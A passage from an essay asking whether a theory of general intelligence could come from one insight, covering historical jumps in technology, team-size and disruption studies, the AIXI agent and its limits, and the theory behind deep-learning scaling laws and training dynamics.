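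Clancy thinks ideas of that kind are the most fragile, because their importance becomes clear only afterwards. Soviet and American mathematicians were partly isolated from each other during the Cold War, and one group could go a long time without learning what the other knew. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When communication opened up, he found that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

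### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden progress by measuring how many years ahead of the previous trend a new record is. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

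The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. In 20 of the trends, they found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than a century. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Among the clear cases, ten events produced a jump of more than a century in at least one trend. These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

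AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, the large clear jumps accounted for an average of only 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. It studied two AI trends: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and errors in image recognition up to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin. Neither trend had a jump of even ten years' progress, though the image result is weak because the data covered only two years before 2012.

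The survey measured performance, and a jump in performance need not come from a new theory. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one of them could fly 1,600 miles without landing.

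New science contributed more clearly to nuclear weapons and to superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while chemical explosives had improved in a thousand years only from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission a few years earlier. But the United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a bomb slightly too small to sustain one would have been almost useless.

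Experiment went ahead of theory with superconductors. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 experimenters found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they had one that did so above 90 kelvin. Grace wonders whether changes in basic science make such jumps more likely, but can't tell from so few cases. The George Washington Bridge comes closest to what the one-insight view predicts, because its designers used a new theory of bridges to give it a main span far longer than any before. But it is one of ten events, and its location between New York and New Jersey also made an unusually long span worth paying for.

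### Are a few papers doing most of the work?

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one advance could matter enormously. The program learned to play Go without any human games and outplayed the versions that had used them. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one large advance shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change a geologist's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen.

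Hanson then suggested looking at citations. Scientists cite most papers rarely and a few very often. A paper he quotes from *Science* shows that this pattern follows the same curve in most disciplines once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. He reasoned that if progress in AI came in unusually large lumps, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He expected that they would not, though he had not yet checked the data for machine learning.

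The test has a serious weakness, which Hanson himself noticed. Scientists might cite papers according to their rank within a field, so that the best paper of the year gets the same share of citations whether it is a revolution or a modest improvement. Every field would then have the same curve, however it progressed. He thought this unlikely. But citations also understate the influence of very deep ideas. For example, physicists use special relativity constantly but seldom cite Einstein's 1905 paper.

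One reader objected with the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, but together they produced a bomb equal to about 22,000 tons of TNT. A theory could develop the same way, with each partial result explaining little until somebody finds the last one. This would look the same in citation counts as a single great insight.

### Do small teams have the new ideas?

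All six of the famous sudden theories came from one or two people, or from a few people working separately. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that this might be a general pattern. In more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, they found that small teams tended to "disrupt" a field while large ones developed existing ideas. If they are right, a funder hoping for one missing insight would have good evidence for backing individuals.

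The result depends on a formula, the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works it cites. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the earlier works. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors stop citing them. For a hypothetical paper with F = 10, B = 5 and R = 85, the index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 85), or 0.05.

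Now suppose the same paper had a longer list of references. Some of the 15 papers that cite it would probably also cite one of the added works, and many more papers would cite those works but not the paper. With F = 7, B = 8 and R = 185, the index is −1/200, or −0.005. The longer list changes the score from mildly disruptive to slightly the opposite, though the discovery is the same.

This matters because large teams cite more papers. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed about 47 million papers and first reproduced the finding that small teams score higher. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the larger teams scored higher. Larger teams also scored higher under a new version of the index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time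 and averages the scores. In a test on six collections of work that experts had recognised as important, the new version identified the recognised papers better than the old one did. Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for comparable papers.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues had earlier found that team size had a positive effect on disruption after adjusting for the number of references and other factors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years, while small teams' best work often takes a decade or more to attract attention. When they ran the same models on older papers, with ten years of citations or more, small teams again scored higher. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because Huang and Xie found their reversal with every citation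 period they tried, from two years to thirty. The two groups adjust for references in different ways and get opposite answers. Huang and Xie's deletions also change which earlier works a paper appears to build on, and prize committees might favour large projects for reasons other than their originality.

So far the evidence doesn't support a general rule that new ideas come from small teams. Even a firm result would be of limited use here, because very few of those millions of papers contain a new theory, and a paper with ten authors may contain one person's insight.

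LessWrong's readers disagree about this too. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* takes the growing number of shared Nobel Prizes as a sign that problems are getting harder for individuals to solve. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* opens with John Steinbeck's claim that "Nothing was ever created by two men", which is hard to reconcile with Watson and Crick's joint discovery of the structure of DNA. Muehlhauser, commenting on the first post in 2013, thought a large organisation could probably build AGI without deep philosophical insight, by combining many specialised modules with general learning methods and a lot of computing power. But he thought a small group with rare philosophical skill might still get there first, as Deutsch had suggested. Large organisations have built the leading systems since then, which supports the first half of his comment as a forecast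 about machines but doesn't show who will produce the theory.

### Choosing the comparison

None of these studies takes a set of theories and measures how long each took to develop. A forecast based on history therefore depends largely on which past cases the forecaster thinks a theory of general intelligence resembles. Four features seem to have helped at least some of the theories that came suddenly. The table compares those theories with the slower ones, and with the study of general intelligence, on each feature.

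| Feature | Sudden cases | Slower cases | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature data | Relativity, natural selection, the double helix | Partly: spectral lines, but poor tables of lift | Plenty of data, but no agreement on what measures generality |
| A sharp anomaly | The missing ether wind; Mercury's 43 arcseconds | Light from hot cavities; low heat capacities | None that researchers agree on |
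| Few interacting parts | Special relativity, the double helix | Carnot's ideal engine | Disputed: Deutsch expects one central ability, Pinker many |
| An exact formal object | Computability, information | Thermodynamics, after Clausius | AIXI, for unlimited computing power only |

General intelligence looks rather unlike the sudden cases on this comparison. The closest thing to an anomaly is perhaps that a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. But no accepted theory predicts how many words either should need, so the difference doesn't point to a particular mistake the way Mercury's orbit did. AI researchers can inspect every part of a neural network and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists can't do with brains. Data about neural networks may therefore mature faster than data about brains did.

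The pattern in the table is weak, though. Darwin had no sharp anomaly or exact formal object, and quantum theorists still needed 25 years despite having excellent anomalies. Four features, each present or absent, give 16 possible combinations, and there are only nine cases, so many different rules would fit them equally well. Even a perfect pattern would prove little. If only 61 per cent of all sudden theories had some feature, six chosen at random would all have it about one time in twenty, and the six in the table were not chosen at random.

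The comparison is also partly circular. Comparing intelligence to computation assumes that it is a compact formal object, while comparing it to engines or aircraft assumes that Wang is right about limited resources. New evidence could still resolve this. If researchers who started from different places arrived at equivalent definitions of intelligence, as happened with computation, we would have good reason to expect the rest of the theory to follow quickly.

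## How far has a theory built from one principle got?

AIXI is the best available test of the hope of defining general intelligence by reasoning alone, as Turing defined computation. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, published it in 2000. He needed no experiments, and the definition fits on one line. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it apparently the first "sound and complete" mathematical theory of rational intelligence. By "complete" he meant that the definition leaves no gaps to fill in later, which is a smaller claim than saying it does everything a complete theory of AGI should do.

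### Predicting with short programs

AIXI starts from a rule for prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict what comes after the data recorded so far, an observer considers every program that a universal computer could run and throws out those whose output doesn't match the data. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The observer then averages the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

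For example, suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32. The shorter program therefore gets 80 per cent of the belief and the longer one 20 per cent.

The rule combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts with Ockham's advice to prefer the simpler ones. If a program generates the data without randomness, the number of wrong predictions the rule makes is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

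### From predicting to acting

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to choose the best sequence of actions when the probabilities of their results are known. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that Hutter's main idea was to replace unknown probabilities with Solomonoff's weighted programs. Each program now represents a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards.

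Suppose the two programs describe a box with two buttons. In both, the left button gives a reward of 1 per press. The right button gives no reward in the 3-bit program and a reward of 3 in the 5-bit program. An agent that has only pressed the left button can't tell which program is correct.

If the agent has one press remaining and considers both programs equally likely, the right button is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent presses right. With Solomonoff's weights, the right button is worth only 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, so the agent presses left.

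With three presses remaining, the agent should try the right button first. Pressing the left button every time earns 3. If the agent starts with the right button, there is an 80 per cent chance that it gets nothing, switches to the left button and earns a total of 2. There is a 20 per cent chance that it gets 3, stays with the right button and earns a total of 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9, or 3.4. The agent experiments because what it learns is worth the risk, without needing a separate rule about curiosity.

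AIXI makes this calculation with every program and every possible sequence of actions:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

- k is the present step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k.
- U is the universal computer, q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.
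- The condition after the colon keeps only the programs that turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into exactly these observations and rewards, including those the agent has already received.
- Each Σ adds up the possibilities, each max takes the value of the best action, and arg max picks the action with that value.

The sums and maximums alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens and then acts again. A chess player plans in a similar way, alternating between the best move and the opponent's possible replies. The formula omits the example's division by the total weight because dividing would change every action's score by the same factor, so the same action would still score highest.

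The history of AIXI fits the one-insight view quite well, since both halves of the theory were in print by 1964, 36 years before one person, Hutter, saw how to combine them.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and his former student Shane Legg turned the same weighting into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and μ is an environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much in the score. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that this makes AIXI the best on average, but that other agents can still beat it in particular environments.

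The preference for simple environments is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a basis for the measure. Goertzel, in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, called the razor an act of faith. Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. But an agent that does well in the simplest environments may not do well in a more complex one, such as a hospital.

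### Versions that can run

No computer can run AIXI. To apply Solomonoff's rule exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Turing's work implies that no general method can identify them all. Hutter describes AIXI as computable "in the limit", meaning that a computer could keep revising its choice until it settled on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be harder to compute than that unless an almost-best action is good enough.

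Hutter also defined a version, AIXItl, that limits programs to l bits and t steps. A computer could run it in principle, but he concedes that it is still impractical. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text. The unlimited ideal also doesn't determine which limited agent is best, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes stronger ones.

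*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that was practical to run. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next symbol from the last few. The agent samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

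Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games this way, and he thought a variant of this agent could do it. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published a single method that learned 49 Atari games, but it used a neural network. Legg and Joel Veness were among the researchers, so AIXI may well have influenced the group's goal, but the method that worked didn't come from the equation.

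### Which universal computer?

The U in the equation stands for one particular universal computer, chosen from infinitely many. A program that is short on one may be long on another. The choice does little harm to pure prediction, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing the computer therefore changes the number of errors by no more than a constant.

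The choice can be disastrous for an agent that acts. If the lengths of the two programs in the button example were reversed, the agent would assign 80 per cent probability to the program in which the right button gives a reward of 3, and it would press right even with only one press left. It could discover that mistake by trying the button, but some mistakes prevent the agent from ever discovering them.

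In a third program, the left button pays 1 until the agent presses the right button, after which neither button ever pays again. With a badly chosen computer, the agent might give this program a probability of 50 per cent, leaving 40 per cent for the original 3-bit program and 10 per cent for the 5-bit one. With n presses remaining, staying with the left button earns n. Trying the right button earns on average 0.4 × (n − 1) + 0.1 × 3n, or 0.7n − 0.4, which is always less than n. The agent therefore presses left. All three programs make the same predictions while it does so, so its beliefs never change and it never tries the right button, however long it runs.

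Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a general version of this. For any policy a computer can carry out, there is a universal computer that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the expected reward stays above some tiny amount. The policy can be to do nothing, and with a suitable computer, doing nothing also gets almost the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

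Leike and Hutter also undermined another argument that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. They showed that the same is true of every policy, however bad, because some computable environment rewards what that policy does and punishes anything else. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of computer. This is very different from the theory of computation, where the separate definitions turned out to agree.

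Nobody has found a convincing way to say which computers are natural, so the obvious remedy of picking a natural one isn't yet available. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Requiring a short translation to some standard computer doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to choose the standard.

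Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. One such agent, BayesExp, does almost as well on average in the long run as an agent that knows its environment, whichever computer its designer chose. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where all its actions are equally good because none of them makes any difference.

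### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their mind. A real AGI would run on hardware that can overheat and that people can copy or switch off. AIXI can't represent this because it considers only environments that a computer could run. No computer can run AIXI, so none of these environments contains AIXI or another agent like it.

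The simplest fix is to apply Solomonoff's rule to the whole history, so that the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this agent in one of the easiest possible environments, which repeats each action back to it, and proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns that this is happening. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent might never produce one by itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem in environments without randomness, but nobody knows whether it works in environments with randomness.

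A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random. An AIXI-like agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach with one serious limitation: the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

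*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. This changes how they behave in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two identical copies of an ordinary rational agent betray each other. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will do, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

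Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can run their agents and that the theory requires every agent to use the same oracle. They say a practical approximation would probably violate one of the theory's central assumptions, that the true universe is among those the agent considers. They also leave open how an agent could safely change its own program or goals.

### Is the ideal any use to a limited mind?

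AIXI isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide which possible explanations deserve its attention. Wang says NARS, the AGI system he designed, doesn't approximate AIXI.

Goertzel raised a related objection with Muehlhauser. One well-known argument for reasoning with probabilities assumes that a reasoner who can reach a conclusion in several ways will judge it equally likely whichever way they reach it. Goertzel pointed out that only a mind with unlimited computing power could do this. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. He said that if he wanted an AI to build an accurate model of the world, he would program it with computable approximations of Solomonoff's rule.

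Chess gives both sides some support. The rule for perfect play is short: follow every line to the end of the game and choose the move that is best against the best replies. No computer can follow this rule from the opening position, but programmers have built very strong chess programs by approximating it. They took the idea of searching ahead from the rule, but it doesn't specify how to judge an unfinished position or which lines to ignore, and much of a program's strength depends on doing both well.

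An approximation can also be close to the ideal on average and fail badly where it matters. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied an agent that plans with a learned predictor, where the predictor's average error relative to the ideal during training is at most η. In the worst case, the extra error in one particular environment is of the order of

κ × η × 2^K

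where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, and κ measures how much more often the agent gets into some situation than the training data did. Each extra bit of complexity can double the error, and 20 extra bits can multiply it by about a million, up to the largest error possible. Planning can make this worse, because the agent tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overestimates.

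Suwandi also proved that the agent's estimates of future reward stay close to the ideal ones if its predictor's average error is small and it rarely enters situations that the training data covered poorly. Muehlhauser's reply therefore holds under conditions that builders could try to meet. But the proof assumes a predictor that is already close to the ideal on average, and Wang's question is how a limited system could get one.

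Other researchers make the limits part of the definition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts everything the agent does to reach a decision as work, including reading its observations, choosing what to compute and updating its beliefs. It measures a task's difficulty by the shortest extra input the agent would need to reach a required standard within a fixed limit on work. A task can therefore be hard for one agent and easy for another that has already built the right tools, a difference that AIXI's equation leaves out.

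### One missing idea or many results?

Of the four things a complete theory of AGI should do, AIXI does best at defining general intelligence. Its definition is more exact than anything Wang or Deutsch offers, though it depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. AIXI doesn't explain what produces intelligence in a system with limited resources.

Its record on prediction is mixed. Hutter asked how a robot controlled by AIXI would behave in society. He cited a proof that it would learn from a teacher, but could only say that it would probably copy itself if copies served its goals. He also expected AIXI to be highly creative, but admitted that nobody had yet formalised or proved this. The ability to create explanations is what Deutsch thinks researchers don't understand.

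AIXI is much less useful than Carnot's ideal engine as a guide to building something. An engineer can calculate how far a real engine falls short of Carnot's limit, but nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence score, so Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximate test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Since 2000, researchers have mostly filled these gaps one at a time, using different mathematics for each. Reflective oracles deal with agents that are part of the world they reason about, and added exploration deals with the problems caused by some bad choices of computer. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that never builds a model of its environment and proves that it becomes nearly optimal in the long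 run if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. All the established agents with such guarantees, including AIXI, relied on models, so even the ideal doesn't settle whether to build a machine that uses one.

The field seems to need many results more than it needs one last idea. AIXI gives some evidence that a full theory doesn't quickly follow from an insight, since Hutter's definition was exact from the start but the rest of the theory has not followed in 26 years. Deutsch and Wang could both reply that AIXI was the wrong insight, because Deutsch wants a theory that explains where new hypotheses come from and Wang wants one that accounts for limited resources.

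A supporter of the one-insight view could reasonably argue that most of the gaps have the same cause. AIXI can't be run, and can't be part of the world it models, because it has unlimited computing power. A good theory of reasoning with limited resources might therefore solve both problems. That would be a great discovery, but it would not by itself fix the agent that refuses to press the right-hand button because it expects a bad outcome. Leike and Hutter point out that any agent that weighs possible environments in this way can have the same problem, and the agent in the example had it while considering only three programs.

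## Has deep learning been led by theory or by experiment?

Unlike AIXI, which is an exact theory that no machine can run, deep learning works well in practice but has many gaps in its theory. In 2017 two well-known researchers argued in public about how much those gaps matter.

When Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won an award for a paper of lasting value at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly. The post adds that alchemists also made many useful discoveries, and compares cryptography before Claude Shannon to alchemy.

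In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. The computer is a poor example, because Turing's theory came first. LeCun explained the pattern by saying that theorists like simple phenomena and won't study a complicated one until it has practical importance.

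LeCun also argued that waiting for theory can delay progress. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would reach a good solution, so for more than ten years most researchers dropped neural networks in favour of methods that came with proofs, although the networks often worked better. LeCun had worked on neural networks himself, so he may be biased, and weak computers probably held them back as well. Still, the episode suggests that funding only methods theorists can already explain risks neglecting methods that work better.

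In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they fix immediate problems. He said that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help, and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" about the small parts of a network, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. He was asking for theory and experiment to develop together. LeCun, who organised workshops for theorists and deep-learning researchers, wanted much the same.

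### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity in deep learning came from experiment. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always 10 per cent, the loss is 2.3, and if p is always 20 per cent, the loss is 1.6.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss L followed a simple formula in the number of parameters N:

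L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N, the model's size, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, which lowers it by about 5 per cent. Halving the loss would require a model about 9,000 times as large. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide extra computing power between model size and training data. With ten times the computing power, a company should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict their exponents. The exponent for data is 0.095, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, which is more than doubling the model's size does. But the formulas for data and size each assume that nothing else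 is in short supply. When computing power is limited, Kaplan and colleagues used another formula, in which the part of the loss that depends on training time shrinks with an exponent of 0.76. More training therefore soon stops helping much, so most of the extra computing power should go towards a larger model.

Companies largely followed the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

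The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, both should be about three times as large. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and is usually lowered gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, so when they measured the loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still too high and the loss was worse than a properly planned short run would have achieved. This distorted their estimate of how much additional data helps. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

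Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule on a large model. Using the same computing budget as Gopher, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That was 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, with a quarter as many parameters.

### Why a fitted curve is not an explanation

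Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they did "not have a solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing the gas's molecules. They hoped that somebody would find the equivalent of statistical mechanics, the theory from which physicists derive the gas law.

They also showed that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If a company kept scaling up as they advised, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two formulas cross at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one of them must fail by then. If we could explain the laws, we would know which one fails and why.

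Formulas that fit the same measurements equally well can make different predictions. Suppose a model's loss is 4 at some size and 3 when the model is 100 times as large. One formula multiplies the loss by three-quarters for every hundredfold increase in size. Another has a minimum loss of 2, because text is partly unpredictable, and halves the loss above that minimum each time. Both match the two measurements exactly. For a model 100 million times as large as the first, the first formula gives 1.3 and the second gives 2.1. More measurements would eventually favour one formula, but a forecaster has to choose before those measurements exist.

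Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula of the second kind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Computing cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model means halving the text. If α and β are equal, the loss is lowest when the last two terms are equal, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters

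D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

This ratio is the same for every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α at about 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to give the familiar 20 tokens per parameter. The algebra is sound, but 0.35 and 2.85 are only fitted values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text, so a company that cleans up its data may have to measure the ratio again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

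Theorists have been trying to derive the curve from something more basic. A popular idea is that it comes from the text, where a few words and facts are very common and most are rare. Suppose the importance of the nth most useful skill is 1/n². The skills after the first 100 then have a total importance of about 1/100, and those after the first 200 about 1/200. If a model learns the most useful skills first, its loss will fall in the same regular way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well the simplified models behind such explanations represent training on real language.

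In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted the exponent for data before training any models. They measured how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much a longer stretch of preceding text reduces uncertainty about the next token. Roughly, more training text lets a model detect fainter links over longer distances, and so use more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the results for models they trained from scratch on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. They call it the first theory to do this for any modern language model, though so far it covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance.

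*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) disputes this kind of explanation. It says that the exponent predicted from language statistics, 0.14 to 0.19, matches the early part of training, but that later training follows an exponent of about 1/3. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove would take between about 40 and 140 times as much training text under the first exponent, and eight times as much under the second. The paper attributes the steeper slope to the way a network turns its calculations into probabilities once it has become confident about the next token, which studying the statistics of language would not explain. Researchers can test this by training models for longer. They have therefore begun to use theory to choose experiments on this question, six years after experiments first raised it.

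### Two surprises and their partial explanations

Experiments with neural networks have also contradicted the standard lesson in statistics that a model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data and then predicts new cases badly. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again.

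Fitting a curve to ten noisy points gives a rough idea of why. A curve with three adjustable numbers misses most of the points but follows the general trend. With ten numbers, exactly one curve passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand numbers, countless curves pass through all ten points, and common training methods tend to find one of the smoother ones.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how theorists explain double descent in linearised networks. The output of these simplified networks changes in direct proportion to any change in their parameters, so theorists can calculate their errors. But unlike real networks, linearised networks don't develop new internal features, and they often need far more data, so the explanation is incomplete.

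The other surprise is about gradient descent, the basic training method, which finds which way the loss slopes and moves the parameters a step downhill. A step with learning rate η in a valley with curvature a multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the parameter jumps to the other side of the valley and lands closer to the bottom. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and every jump lands further away. The jumps start to grow when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

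By this calculation, training should break down if the curvature goes above the boundary. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, while training continues successfully. A year later Damian and colleagues explained that as the jumps grow, they push the parameters towards a flatter part of the valley, which lowers the curvature again. By 2025 Cohen's group could closely predict the parameters' average path, as Simon and colleagues recount. They still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

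### From theory to training settings

The maximal update parametrization is the clearest example of engineers learning something useful from theory. It is a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates as the network gets wider, with more units in each layer. Theorists found it between about 2018 and 2021 by studying idealized networks of infinite width.

In a simplified layer of 10,000 units, each unit contributes about +1 or −1 at random, and the output is the sum of these contributions multiplied by some scale. Most of the contributions cancel, leaving a sum of around 100, so the traditional scale is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which gives an output of about 1. Training moves the units together, so their changes add up instead of cancelling. To change the output by 1, each unit only has to change by 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. In a wider network, each has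 to change even less. At infinite width the units don't change at all, so these networks, which researchers called "lazy", learn no new features.

Now suppose the scale is 1/10,000. Each unit has to change by 1 to change the output by 1, and the same is true with 100 units and a scale of 1/100. Because the units change by the same amount at every width, training looks similar in small and large networks. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that if the settings depend on width in this kind of way, and training neither explodes nor stalls, the features at infinite width either stay frozen or evolve.

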